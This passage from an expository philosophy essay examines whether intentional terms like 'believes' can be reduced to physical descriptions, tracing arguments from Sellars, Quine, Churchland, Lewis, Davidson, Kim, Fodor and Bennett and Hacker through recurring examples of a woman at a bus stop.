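According to *On Sellars’ Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity* (2020), Sellars's claim concerned the "order of conceiving", or how people came to have the idea of a thought, and not the "order of being". He was therefore not claiming that people could not think until they could talk, though the story can give that impression. Similarly, physicists learned to think of gas molecules by comparing them with small solid balls, although molecules existed long before balls did. Sellars could therefore agree with Chisholm that thoughts produce meaningful speech. They still disagreed about whether someone can understand "'Hund' means dog" without already having the idea of a thought. Chisholm's examples about Karl suggest that this is impossible, but Sellars thought it was possible because we say what a word means by comparing its use with that of one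 of our own words. He thought that this differs from describing behaviour as much as saying what people ought to do does.

Neither position helps the physiologist much. If Sellars is right, we may be able to explain "believes" in terms of "means", but "means" is not a mechanistic word either.

### Quine's double standard

W. V. O. Quine agreed with Chisholm that we cannot explain intentional words without using others of the same family. In section 45 of *Word and Object* (1960), he first showed how far we can get without them. His *stimulus meaning* of a sentence is roughly the patterns of stimulation that would prompt a speaker to assent to it or dissent from it. Karl's fox is not a problem for this definition, because a fox that looks like a dog stimulates his eyes much as a dog would. We can then say, near enough, that someone believes there is a rabbit there if he has just had a suitable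 stimulation and knows how to use a sentence with the same stimulus meaning as our "There's a rabbit". With a little adjustment, we can say something similar about a dog that believes there is a rabbit there.

But most beliefs are not about things in plain view, like a rabbit. For example, no particular stimulation goes with the belief that the bus company changed its timetable last year. Quine thought that when we report a belief like that, we imagine ourselves in the other person's state of mind and say what would come naturally to us in it. We do this even when we report what a mouse believes. He regarded such reports as a kind of dramatic performance that can be better or worse for a given purpose, with no fixed standard for how far our words may differ from anything the believer would say.

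Quine saw two ways to respond to the failure of definition. One is to conclude that intentional words are indispensable and need a science of their own. The other, which he chose, is to conclude that they have no sound basis and that a science of them would be empty. He still used "believes" in daily life, and recommended it where the aim was only to clear up a verbal confusion. But in describing the ultimate structure of reality, he allowed only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* notes that he does not dismiss terms he distrusts as meaningless, but denies that they deserve a place in an objective account of the world.

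Irreducibility alone would not justify this. The dissertation *Chisholm on Intentionality* discusses the argument that we can't draw conclusions about what exists from a failure to translate intentional sentences, because some non-psychological things also require intentional descriptions. Quine's further reason was the *indeterminacy of translation*, his thesis that two manuals for translating a foreign language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and yet disagree with each other. If he is right, and if reporting a belief involves translating it into our words, there may be no fact about which report is correct. Those who reject that thesis can accept everything he says about definition and still think that people have beliefs.

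### Churchland's case for elimination

Quine kept "believes" for everyday use, but Paul Churchland thought we might one day stop using it altogether. In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), he argued that our everyday understanding of one another is an empirical theory, usually called *folk psychology*. Its theoretical terms include "belief" and "desire", and its generalisations include the claim that people who fear something want it not to happen. Like any theory, it could be false, and if it is false enough, there are no beliefs, just as there is no vital spirit.

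Churchland gave three reasons for expecting this. Folk psychology explains little about mental illness, sleep, memory or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It has hardly progressed since the ancient Greeks. And it does not fit with the physical sciences, which increasingly fit with one another.

The best-known reply is that Churchland contradicts himself by asserting his position. To assert something sincerely is to express a belief, and to argue for it is to offer reasons for believing it. If Churchland is right, he has no beliefs to express, so it seems that he has not asserted anything. Lynne Rudder Baker developed this objection in *Saving Belief* (1987). Churchland had anticipated it with a parallel. A defender of vital spirit might say that anyone who denies its existence must be dead, and that a dead man's words mean nothing. This begs the question, because anyone who denies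 that vital spirit exists also denies that life requires it. Churchland likewise denies that assertion requires belief. The parallel answers the charge of contradiction, but biologists can explain what keeps us alive without vital spirit, and Churchland had no comparable account of what makes an utterance an assertion.

Terence Horgan and James Woodward, in "Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay" (1985), objected that a theory about why people act as they do need not also explain sleep, and that Churchland set too high a standard for how neatly a true theory must fit with neuroscience. Other philosophers, including Robert Gordon in 1986, argued that we predict what others will do mainly by imagining ourselves in their place, not by using a theory. This is close to Quine's description of reporting beliefs. If they are right, Churchland's premise that we use a theory is weaker, although one could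 still ask whether the states we ascribe in this way are real.

Churchland's list of folk psychology's failures shows at most that it is incomplete. To show that there are no beliefs, he would need evidence that its predictions about ordinary action are mostly wrong. But people who arrange to meet at a bus stop usually do meet there, as folk psychology predicts.

### Defining the mental terms all at once

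The circle in the umbrella case appeared because we tried to define belief first and then desire. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, defined all the mental terms together, using a technique from the logician Frank Ramsey. Lewis compared the method to a detective's reconstruction of a murder. The detective tells the guests that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body, and describes what each of them did. Nobody has explained the names, but the guests can understand them from the story as names for whichever three people did those things. If the guests learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did them, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

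Here is a theory of belief and desire in three sentences:

1. Rain falling in front of a person's open eyes tends to cause her to believe that it is raining.
2. A recent soaking tends to cause a person to want to stay dry.
3. Believing that it is raining and wanting to stay dry together tend to cause a person to pick up an umbrella as she leaves the house.

Call the theory *T*[*b*, *w*], where *b* stands for believing that it is raining and *w* for wanting to stay dry. The other words, such as "rain", "umbrella" and "cause", are ones we understood already. To form the *Ramsey sentence*, we replace the two mental terms with variables and say that something satisfies the result:

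- There are states *x* and *y* such that rain falling in front of a person's open eyes tends to put her in *x*, a recent soaking tends to put her in *y*, and being in both tends to cause her to pick up an umbrella as she leaves the house.

In symbols this is ∃*x*∃*y* *T*[*x*, *y*], which contains no mental words. We can now define both terms at once by taking ⟨*b*, *w*⟩ to be the only pair ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ for which *T*[*x*, *y*] is true. Believing that it is raining is the first state in that pair, and wanting to stay dry is the second.

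The definition of each state still mentions the other, but this is no more circular than a pair of simultaneous equations. If *a* + *b* = 10 and *a* − *b* = 4, neither equation alone determines *a*, but together they give *a* = 7 and *b* = 3. The woman who likes getting wet is no longer a counterexample, because she is in state *x* but not in state *y*. Chisholm's qualifications about Jones also become useful, as further sentences of the theory. For example, the theory can include the sentence that Jones will relax only if he takes the woman to be his aunt, with another variable in place of "takes".

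Suppose a physiologist then discovers that neural states *N*₁ and *N*₂, and no other pair, have these causes and effects. It follows that believing that it is raining is *N*₁. Lewis stressed that this identity is deduced from the meaning of the mental term and the physiological discovery. Many philosophers had supposed instead that scientists first find a correlation between mental and neural states and then posit an identity because it is simpler. The neural state may differ between species, or even between people, so a visitor with a strange nervous system could still believe that it is raining.

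The three-sentence theory would not define anything, because many pairs satisfy it. Rain in front of the woman's eyes also puts her retina into a certain state, which helps cause her to pick up the umbrella, as does each later stage on the way to her hand. Lewis held that terms name nothing when many pairs satisfy the theory, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. The remedy is to add more of what everyone knows about belief. For example, she can come to believe that it is raining by hearing it on the roof, and she can go on believing it after she shuts her eyes. The state of her retina can't arise or persist in these ways.

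Lewis proposed building the full theory from all the common-knowledge platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and bodily responses affect one another. He required only that most of them be true. He suggested that words such as "belief" mean what they would have meant if someone had introduced them as theoretical terms. He called that story Sellars's myth and did not think it had really happened. He admitted that he had not tested this hypothesis, but he thought it explained why behaviourism had seemed plausible and why the platitudes sound true by definition.

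### What the method leaves open

The method removes the mental words, which Chisholm had doubted anyone could do. It does not translate "believes" into the vocabulary of nerve cells, because the definition mentions only causes, effects and states of an unspecified kind. A complete version might also still contain intentional words. Lewis wanted the theory to be stated in terms of motor responses, but most of what everyone knows about belief concerns actions, such as going to meet an aunt or trying to keep dry. If we replace descriptions of these actions with descriptions of muscle movements, the resulting sentences may not be common knowledge, or may not be true.

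The definition also makes the existence of beliefs depend on common-sense psychology. Lewis wrote that mental terms "stand or fall together", so if that theory fails, none of them names anything. He was confident that it would not fail, and in *Reduction of Mind* he still called himself a realist about the mind and a reductive materialist. Churchland could accept this account of what "belief" means and conclude that there are no beliefs. Churchland complained that alchemists could have used functional definitions to protect their "spirits" from refutation, but Lewis's method gives no such protection, since nothing comes near to doing what the alchemists' theory required. The dispute is about how wrong the platitudes are and how much error the definition allows. On the second point, Lewis said only that a near enough fit is hard to analyse but easy to understand.

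The toy theory treats "believing that it is raining" as the name of a single state, but the full theory can't name a separate state for each belief because there are far too many things to believe. Lewis therefore took belief to be one state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. The platitudes would then be general, such as that people tend to do what they believe will bring about what they want. But many different assignments of beliefs and desires could satisfy a platitude like that. If the woman leaves her umbrella at home, she may think it is dry and want to stay dry, or think it is raining and want to get wet. Rain in front of her eyes helps rule out the first possibility. It is much less clear which causes would settle whether she believes that the company changed its timetable last year.

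## Can there be laws that connect mental and physical descriptions?

If Lewis is right, physiologists might discover which neural state is the belief that it is raining, at least in human beings. They would then have a law linking the two, since anyone in that state would have that belief. In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson denied that there could be strict laws of this kind. He used this claim to argue that mental events are physical, though it may sound like support for dualism.

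### Davidson's argument

Davidson takes events to be particular happenings with a date, such as the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79. An event is mental if some description in mental terms picks it out, and physical if some description in physical terms does, so nothing prevents one event from being both. His mental terms are verbs such as "believes", "intends" and "notices", in uses that pass Chisholm's test of replacing one name with another. In steps, the argument is this:

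1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones.
2. Where one event causes another, a strict law covers the two events under some description of each.
3. No strict law links mental descriptions with physical ones.
4. No strict law uses mental descriptions alone.
5. So the strict law that covers a mental event and its physical cause or effect must describe both in physical terms.
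6. An event with a physical description is a physical event.
7. So every mental event that causes a physical event, or that a physical event causes, is itself physical.

The woman at the bus stop illustrates the first premise. The approaching bus causes her to believe that a bus is coming, and her belief helps cause her arm to go up.

In the second premise, a strict law mentions everything that could prevent the effect. "Struck matches light" is not strict, because damp matches don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that a strict law can be probabilistic, as long as nothing further could explain why the effect sometimes fails to occur. Quantum mechanics is therefore no objection to the premise. Davidson assumed the premise in 1970 and defended it later, but his defence seems to show at most that causes require laws of some kind, which might have exceptions.

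A law that covers two events need not use the words in which we first described them. Suppose a burst water main delayed the number 12 bus, and the burst was the lead story in the evening paper. Then the event in the lead story delayed the bus, but there is no law that events in lead stories delay buses. Davidson thinks that "her coming to believe that a bus was coming" likewise picks out a cause in words that no strict law contains.

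The argument includes the fourth premise because physical accidents interfere with mental life. A woman who has decided to catch the bus may slip on the ice and forget about the bus, and a law stated only in terms of beliefs and decisions could not account for the ice. Davidson takes the strict law to be physical because he expects physics to describe a closed system, with nothing outside it to interfere.

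Davidson called his position *anomalous monism*. It is monism because it holds that all events, including mental ones, are physical. It is anomalous because it holds that no strict laws cover mental events under their mental descriptions, or link those descriptions to physical ones. On this view, we can know that a woman's coming to believe that a bus is approaching is some physical event without knowing which one. Davidson thought that even someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might be unable to predict or explain a single mental event described as mental.

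### Belief and the standard of rationality

Most of the controversy concerns the third premise, which Davidson supports by comparing belief with length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If our measurements seemed to show otherwise, we might suspect the test or decide that the rods had stretched. But if we gave up the principle, we could no longer assign lengths to anything.

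The corresponding principles for belief are those of rationality. As the umbrella case showed, we can't read off a person's beliefs one at a time from what she does. So we look for a whole set of beliefs, desires and intentions that makes her largely consistent and, in Davidson's words, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by our own standards. (Dennett's intentional stance relies on a similar assumption.) People make mistakes, but we can identify them only against a background of things people have got right. Physics has constitutive principles too, such as the one about length, but none of them requires the states of a nervous system to make sense in light of one another.

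Suppose the woman tells a neighbour at the stop that she is going to the hospital. At 8.05 she says "There's the 12" and lets it go without her, although the 12 goes to the hospital. We might conclude that she thinks the 12 goes somewhere else and expects to take a different route. At 8.09 her brother gets off another bus. She hands him his lunch and gets on the 12 behind it. We now have to revise several claims about what she was thinking at 8.05. She knew where the 12 went and did not expect to take a different route. She also believed that her brother was about to arrive, and she wanted to give him his lunch more than she wanted to be early.

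If a portable scanner had recorded the activity in her cortex at 8.05, the recording would not have changed when we revised our account of her beliefs, and it need not have contained any error. We revised the account because the new one makes better sense of everything she did.

A defender of strict laws can reply that only our opinion changed. Perhaps the scanner recorded a state that always goes with the belief that the 12 goes to the hospital, and a physiologist who knew the law could have corrected us at 8.05. Davidson answers that trusting such a law completely would commit us to ascribing the belief whenever the neural state occurred, even if it made little sense given the person's other attitudes. That would be "changing the subject", because we would no longer be holding our ascriptions to the standard that makes them ascriptions of belief. This is a good reason to expect that we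 would abandon the supposed law if it conflicted with the rest of our evidence about someone, but a weaker reason to think that such conflicts must occur.

The fact that beliefs depend on one another doesn't show that there can be no laws connecting mental and physical descriptions. Davidson later acknowledged that all systems of measurement have this feature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 1970, he admitted that nothing he could say about the irreducibility of the mental deserved to be called a proof.

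Jaegwon Kim tried to give a tighter argument in 1985, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* sets out. He started from the principle that anyone who believes that *p*, and that *p* entails *q*, also believes that *q*. Kim treated this as a necessary truth, because we would not ascribe the first two beliefs to someone who lacked the third. If strict laws matched the first two beliefs with one brain state and the third with another, we could derive the principle from a physical law by which the first brain state leads to the second. But physical laws could have been different, so a principle that rested on one would not be necessary. Kim concluded that to keep the principle we must reject the matching laws. However, people often fail to draw conclusions from what they believe, and Davidson himself denied that strict laws determine which beliefs go together.

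### How far apart the two vocabularies are

Davidson attacked talk of separate worlds, so it would be a mistake to read him as saying that mental and physical descriptions belong to different ones. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) considers the claim that people might have systems of concepts so different that no significant part of one person's language could be translated into another's. Those who make the claim often say that such people see the world from different points of view. Davidson replied that we can make sense of different points of view only if we can plot them on a common system of coordinates, which the claim rules out.

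Davidson also asked what could persuade us that the speakers of an untranslatable language had concepts at all. To credit them with beliefs of any complexity, we would have to interpret what they say. He argued that we can't get around this by supposing that their language is mostly true but untranslatable, because we don't understand what it is for their sentences to be true independently of translating them into our own language.

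Partial failures of translation are easier to understand, because we can describe them in terms of what we share with the speaker. Davidson's example is a companion who watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. He may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch. We can choose between these explanations only because we agree with him about nearly everything else in view.

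In the same way, the physiologist and the woman's neighbour agree about which woman they are discussing, which bus is coming and what time it is. Davidson holds that they may even be describing the same event in her life. He also allows rough generalisations connecting the two kinds of description. He denies only that anyone could sharpen these into strict laws without giving up one of the vocabularies. Davidson's 1974 argument is about whole languages, so it doesn't directly rule out incommensurability between two sets of terms within English, the kind Kuhn said he had meant.

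Davidson also imagined a Minister of Scientific Language who orders people to stop talking about thoughts and feelings and to talk about physiological states instead. Even if they obey, the minister can't be sure that anything but the words has changed, because people may use the new phrases to mean what they meant by the old ones. If a woman says "My cortex is in state P" whenever she would once have said "I think it's raining", and takes her umbrella, she still seems to be telling us what she thinks.

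### Sellars's two images

In "Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man" (1962), Sellars had asked how the two kinds of description fit together if neither can be derived from the other. He contrasted the *manifest image* of the world, whose central figures are persons who act for reasons, with the *scientific image*, in which a person is a complicated system of entities that theories postulate. He treated science as the final authority on what exists. But he held that we have to join talk of persons to the scientific image, because no amount of further scientific description would produce it.

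His reason was that to treat someone as a person is to treat her as a member of a community whose shared intentions settle what its members ought to do. "The driver ought to have stopped" applies a standard to what the driver did, rather than reporting an extra ingredient in him that physiologists have so far missed. The facts still matter to whether we should apply the standard. If a scan shows that he was having a seizure as he passed the stop, we withdraw the criticism, although nothing in the scan is about what drivers ought to do.

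Sellars was more hopeful than Davidson about thoughts themselves. He saw no obstacle in principle to scientists identifying them with states of the nervous system, but he thought norms could not be derived from physical descriptions. If Davidson is right that we apply a standard of rationality whenever we ascribe a belief, it is difficult to separate thoughts from norms in this way.

### Kim's objection

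In *The myth of non-reductive materialism* (1989), Kim argued that anomalous monism leaves mental properties with no causal role. Suppose a loudspeaker announces that the number 12 bus is cancelled, and the sound cracks a loose pane of glass. The announcement caused the damage, but what it was about made no difference, since an equally loud announcement about a train would also have cracked the glass. Kim worried that the woman's belief causes her arm to move in much the same way. On Davidson's view, the belief is a brain event whose physical properties bring it under a strict law. That law is enough to account for the movement of her arm, so the fact that the event was also a belief about a bus seems irrelevant.

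According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson first replied that events cause other events however we describe them, so it is a mistake to ask which of an event's properties caused the effect. This reply is consistent with the rest of his view, but it doesn't remove the worry, because we can still ask which properties explain the effect, and in the case of the glass the answer is obvious.

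Davidson also appealed to *supervenience*, the principle that two events can't differ mentally unless they differ physically. If the woman had believed something else, there would have been some physical difference, and that difference might have affected her arm. But the physical difference alone still seems to explain any effect on her arm. And if physical properties fix mental ones, there would seem to be strict laws leading from the physical to the mental after all. Davidson suggested that these connections, too, hold only when other things are equal.

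Davidson's best reply is that the physical law and the belief explain different things. If we ask the woman why she raised her arm and she tells us about muscle contractions, she has not answered the question. She raised it to stop the bus, and we can understand that only by mentioning what she believed and wanted. But we also think that her belief helps to explain why a physical object, her hand, was above her head at 8.05. The reply does not address this, so Kim's objection still has some force. The objection assumes, however, that only properties that appear in strict laws can make a causal difference. Someone who rejects that assumption can agree with Davidson that there are no strict laws about beliefs and still hold that beliefs make a difference to what happens.

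### Laws with exceptions

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, points out that laws outside basic physics typically have exceptions. For example, rivers wear away the outer bank of a bend unless somebody has lined it with concrete. If geologists can explain the shape of a valley with generalisations like that, psychologists can presumably use equally imperfect ones to explain what people do. Davidson could accept this, since he thought that most science consists of generalisations that we can make precise only by changing to a different vocabulary. But then psychology differs less from geology than his argument from rationality suggests. Geology also seems to lack strict laws in its own terms, even though geologists don't have to interpret what they study as rational.

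Fodor had a separate argument against reduction, which does not depend on rationality. To reduce economics to physics, we would need a bridge law for every kind of thing that economic laws are about. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list of alternatives that have nothing of interest to physics in common. A bridge law would also have to cover every form of money that people could have used but never did.

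Fodor thought that some properties we can describe in physical terms are of no use to any science. For example, some things have been moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no law of nature applies to them for that reason. He expected the same to be true of the physical description of money, and perhaps of the neural description of a psychological state. Nervous systems may do the same psychological job in many different ways, and an automaton might do it with no neurons at all. Philosophers call this *multiple realisation*. Every particular monetary exchange and every particular belief could still be a physical event. Fodor therefore agreed with Davidson that mental events can be physical events without bridge laws, but he thought that whether such laws exist is an empirical question.

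One answer is to look for laws that each cover a single species. *The myth of non-reductive materialism* holds that defining mental states by their causal roles is compatible with reducing them separately in each species. A law about human beings would not have to apply to octopuses. This works only if human brains are sufficiently alike, and perhaps only if each person's brain stays sufficiently similar over time.

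Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, questioned how physically varied the members of a scientific kind can be. He compared psychological states that have different physical bases with jade, which is two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Results from studying only jadeite would give us little reason to expect the same of nephrite. Similarly, if pain is physically quite different in people and in octopuses, we may learn little about pain in general by studying people. Fodor can reply that Gresham's law seems to hold for both coins and banknotes, despite their physical differences. The better comparison probably varies from one psychological state to another.

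Even where Fodor's argument succeeds, physics can still explain a good deal. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, distinguishes the claim that physics can explain every particular occurrence a special science explains from the claim that it can explain every law of that science. The many physical forms of money are a difficulty for the second claim, but a physicist might still explain how one particular coin got from a purse to a till.

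### Weber, Fechner and Stevens

Psychologists have been publishing laws about sensation since the nineteenth century, and they look like counterexamples to Davidson. In the 1830s Ernst Weber found that the smallest difference in weight a person can notice is roughly a constant fraction of the weight she starts with. If *I* is the intensity of the stimulus and Δ*I* is the smallest noticeable change, then:

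Δ*I* / *I* = *k*

For example, if *k* is 0.025, a person who can just notice an extra 2.5 grams on a 100-gram weight will need an extra 25 grams on a kilogram.

In 1860 Gustav Fechner added the assumption that every just noticeable difference is an equal step in sensation. It follows that the strength of the sensation, *S*, grows with the logarithm of the intensity:

*S* = *c* log(*I* / *I*₀)

Here *I*₀ is the weakest intensity that the person can detect, and *c* is a constant. Each doubling of the intensity adds the same amount to the sensation. A century later S. S. Stevens asked people to assign numbers directly to how bright or loud things seemed to them. He found that their answers fitted a power law better:

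*S* = *kIⁿ*

The constant *k* here is not Weber's fraction, and the exponent *n* depends on the sense involved. For brightness, *n* is about a third in standard conditions, so a light must be eight times as intense to look twice as bright. Fechner's law and Stevens's can't both be true of the same quantity, and the choice between them depends partly on what we count as measuring a sensation.

None of these laws is strict. Weber's fraction rises for very faint stimuli, and a light looks much brighter to someone who has just left a dark cinema. Davidson allowed rough laws, so these examples would refute him only if we could remove all the exceptions while still using both mental and physical terms. Physiology may account for the exceptions involving faint stimuli and the dark cinema. Other exceptions involve what the observer wants. If a psychologist pays her for every faint light she detects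 and doesn't fine her for false alarms, she will say "yes" more often. This resembles the behaviourist's problem with the umbrella, but here psychologists can compare how often she says "yes" with and without a light, and so estimate how well she detects lights separately from how willing she is to report them.

The examples also fall largely outside Davidson's subject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he limited anomalous monism to propositional attitudes, and his argument from rationality has no obvious application to pains and tickles. The experience of one light looking twice as bright as another seems to belong with pains and tickles, because an observer can't have good or bad reasons for it. So the laws of Weber, Fechner and Stevens show that Davidson's argument leaves room for strict laws about some of what we ordinarily call mental, but they don't refute him.

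### The Müller-Lyer figure

The figure that Franz Müller-Lyer published in 1889 raises the same issue as sensations of brightness, but for a state that can be mistaken. It has two lines of equal length, one with an arrowhead at each end and the other with fins that open outwards. The line with the fins looks longer, even after a viewer measures both lines and finds that they are equal.

The requirement that her beliefs fit together doesn't extend to how things look to her. If one line's looking longer to her were simply a belief that it is longer, she would now have contradictory beliefs, and charity would require us to look for a better interpretation. But nobody thinks she is confused. If she bets ten pounds that the lines are equal, that is excellent evidence that she believes they are, but no evidence that the illusion has gone away.

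Some philosophers, including David Armstrong, have said that in such cases the perceiver is inclined to believe, but her other knowledge prevents her from doing so. Even if they are right, the inclination persists despite everything she knows about the lines. She doesn't revise it in response to reasons, the way she would revise a belief about the bus timetable.

A defender of Davidson could point out that we often learn how the lines in a visual illusion look to someone by interpreting what she says. If she used "longer" to mean "shorter" and we didn't realize it, we would get the illusion the wrong way round. So gathering the evidence involves charity. But interpreting a geologist's report also requires charity, and it doesn't follow that rationality is part of what it is to be a rock.

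Whether the rationality premise covers perception therefore depends on the report. If the woman sees *that* the lines are equal, by using a ruler, she believes that they are equal, and the argument applies to her. If she merely sees the lines, the report is true whatever she takes them to be. Davidson suggested that sentences such as "He perceives the moon" might fall outside his definition of the mental. "The line with the fins looks longer to her" attributes a false content, but how the line looks to her does not have to fit with the rest of what she believes. Davidson's argument gives no reason to deny that a strict law could connect a state like that with her brain. Vision scientists who look for such a law still have to deal with multiple realisation, but they may be able to do that by restricting the law to human beings.

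## Can a brain, or part of a brain, see or believe?

Davidson applied his standard of rationality to people. When we revised our account of what the woman at the bus stop believed, we were trying to make sense of her, not her cortex. But neuroscientists often write that a brain believes or decides something, or that one half of it sees a picture. If such sentences are literally true, intentional vocabulary already applies to the things mechanistic vocabulary describes, and the two vocabularies are closer than they have seemed so far.

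Daniel Dennett introduced the usual terms for discussing this in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). He distinguished the *personal level*, at which we describe people and what they feel and do, from the *subpersonal level* of brains and events in the nervous system. His example was pain. Suppose the bus door closes on the woman's finger and she snatches her hand away. She is in pain, she knows which finger hurts, and that is why she moved. Dennett thought this was all we could say in the personal vocabulary. She can't tell us how she located the pain, because she didn't do anything to locate it. To say more, we have to describe her nerves and brain, and then, in his view, we are no longer talking about pain.

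Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defends this early distinction, which she thinks Dennett later abandoned. She warns against treating it as simply a distinction between wholes and parts. We ascribe pressure to a mass of gas and not to its molecules, but the motion of the molecules also explains what the gas laws explain. In contrast, nothing in the woman's nervous system explains why it made sense for her to pull her hand away.

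Hornsby seems right about reasons, but Dennett's claim that physiological explanations are no longer about pain is too strong. People who stub a toe often feel a sharp pain and then, a second or so later, a duller one. Physiologists explain the delay by two kinds of nerve fibre that conduct at different speeds. This explains something the sufferer noticed about her own pain, without having to suppose that the fibres are in pain.

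### The mereological fallacy

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that many neuroscientists talk nonsense when they say that brains see, know or decide. They called the error the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes, because it ascribes to part of an animal attributes that make sense only when ascribed to the whole animal. They admitted that the error is not strictly a fallacy, since it is not an inference, but they thought it leads to bad inferences.

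The idea that the whole person, rather than a part, sees or believes has a long history. Aristotle wrote that saying the soul is angry is like saying it weaves or builds, and that it is better to say a man does these things with his soul. Wittgenstein, in section 281 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, restricted words such as "sees", "is blind" and "is conscious" to human beings and whatever behaves like them. Anthony Kenny used this remark to criticize psychologists in "The Homunculus Fallacy" (1971), whose title comes from the Latin for "little man". *Minds, Brains, and Capacities* quotes his objection to the "reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects".

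Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, start from the behaviour that gives us grounds for saying that an animal sees, such as moving closer to see better, looking under hedges and leaping out of the way of a predator. They hold that anyone who learns the word "see" learns to count this behaviour as showing that an animal sees, whereas spots merely happen to accompany measles. A visual cortex does not peer or leap, and nothing would count as its doing so. They conclude that "her visual cortex sees the bus" is senseless rather than false. Denying the sentence is no better. *Situated Psychopathology* says that a brain that cannot see is not therefore blind, just as a sandwich is neither awake nor asleep.

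Bennett and Hacker deny that this is behaviourism. The woman may see the bus and give no sign of it. They require only that it should make sense to describe a thing as behaving in ways that show sight. (They also think it a mistake to say that computers literally remember or calculate, though not a mistake about parts.)

*Neuroscience and Philosophy* (Bennett, Hacker and colleagues, 2007) contains the argument and replies by Dennett and John Searle. Dennett complained that he had made the same point decades earlier. Bennett and Hacker disagree. Dennett's reason for denying in 1969 that brains are in pain was that pains are non-mechanical and brain processes are mechanical. But timekeeping and flying are mechanical too, and they belong to the whole clock or aeroplane, not to the clock's fusee (the grooved cone that evens out the pull of the spring) or the aeroplane's engines. On the other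 hand, a leg can hurt and a head can itch, so some of the words Dennett would call non-mechanical do apply to parts of an animal.

These examples separate the two positions, but they also show that little follows from the fact that a brain is a part. A clock's fusee doesn't keep time, but it does have a weight, as the clock does. We have to go back to the point about behaviour to decide whether "sees" is more like "keeps time" or "has a weight", so the argument depends almost entirely on that point.

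### Searle on persons, bodies and brains

Searle objected that the brain is part of a person's body, not part of the person, so ascribing thought to a brain does not confuse a part with its whole. Bennett and Hacker answer that Jack's brain is as much a part of Jack, the human being, as his legs are. They suggest that "part of the person" sounds odd because we use "person" mainly to indicate someone's moral and legal standing. Similarly, when they wrote, London was part of the United Kingdom, which belonged to the European Union, but London was not itself a member. Their answer seems adequate, though not much depends on it. Searle thought that the supposed error was really what Ryle called a category mistake, and Humphries, in *Do Brains Think?*, agrees and argues that most of the criticism still holds if the error is described that way.

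A more serious objection is that Bennett and Hacker confuse the conditions for applying a word with the conditions for the existence of what it describes. They reply that they know the difference between pain and pain behaviour. But even if people learn "sees" by watching whole animals, the word might still apply to things that could not behave like that. People learned the word "star" by looking at points of light in the night sky, and astronomers later found that the sun is a star. Bennett and Hacker would say that "sees" is different, because the behaviour that shows sight is part of what gives the word its meaning. Searle would need to show that this behaviour is not part of the meaning, and Bennett and Hacker would need to show that no discovery could change our minds about which behaviour matters.

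Searle also held that consciousness occurs in the brain much as digestion occurs in the stomach. Bennett and Hacker reply that you can see food being digested if you open a stomach, but to see thinking you should look at a chess player, not at his brain. Sage, in a review of *Neuroscience and Philosophy*, finds this feeble. He suggests that they would once have similarly dismissed the idea that the heart pumps blood. But the heart contracts and pushes blood out, which is all that pumping is, so physiologists didn't have to change the word's meaning to apply it to the heart. Sage's example shows that a discovery can justify applying a familiar verb to an organ, but it leaves open whether the cortex does what "see" describes.

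### Parts that "sort of" believe

Dennett agreed that no part of a brain has beliefs in the full sense. But he thought that parts could have beliefs in a weaker, "sort of" sense. When a woman walks towards a doorway, for example, some region of her brain might sort of believe that the door in front of her is open. He compared this with a small child who sort of believes that her father is a doctor, although she has only a hazy idea of what doctors are. According to Sage, he regarded it as an empirical discovery that parts of the brain do things very like guessing and deciding. He also argued that this way of talking had helped scientists find better explanations, and that there is no fixed set of rules of usage for them to break.

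Dennett's extended use is part of a strategy for dealing with a different problem about homunculi. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, separates Kenny's complaint, which is about applying words to the wrong things, from a complaint about explanation. If we explain how the woman sees the bus by saying that something in her brain looks at the image on her retina, we then have to explain how that thing sees, and if it needs a viewer inside it, the explanation will never end. Dennett's remedy was to divide the work among many homunculi, each stupider than the whole person, and to keep dividing it. Each stage requires less intelligence than the one before, so the regress stops at jobs simple enough for a machine, such as comparing the brightness of two neighbouring points.

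Bennett and Hacker answer that the child can be said to half-believe because she meets some of the criteria for believing, though not others. She says "Daddy is a doctor" and points to his office when asked where the doctor is. If she sees the cat run under the sofa, she toddles over to look for it. Part of a brain meets none of the criteria. If it can still sort of believe, they say, then brains are also sort of oceans, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. They also ask whether a sort-of belief gives part of a brain a reason for acting, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

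Scientists who stretch a word have to know which inferences still hold. Bennett and Hacker accept that comparing electricity with flowing water helped physicists. A higher voltage drives more current through a wire, much as a higher pressure drives more water through a pipe, but nobody infers that electricity will leak from a cut wire as water leaks from a cut pipe. If "this region sort of believes that the door is open" means that cells there respond to open doorways and help to steer the person through them, the sentence is clear and may well be true. But then the facts about the cells explain the person's behavior, and "sort of believes" is a label for those facts. Dennett could plausibly reply that the label helped researchers look for them, but that would show only that it is useful for finding explanations, not that it is one.

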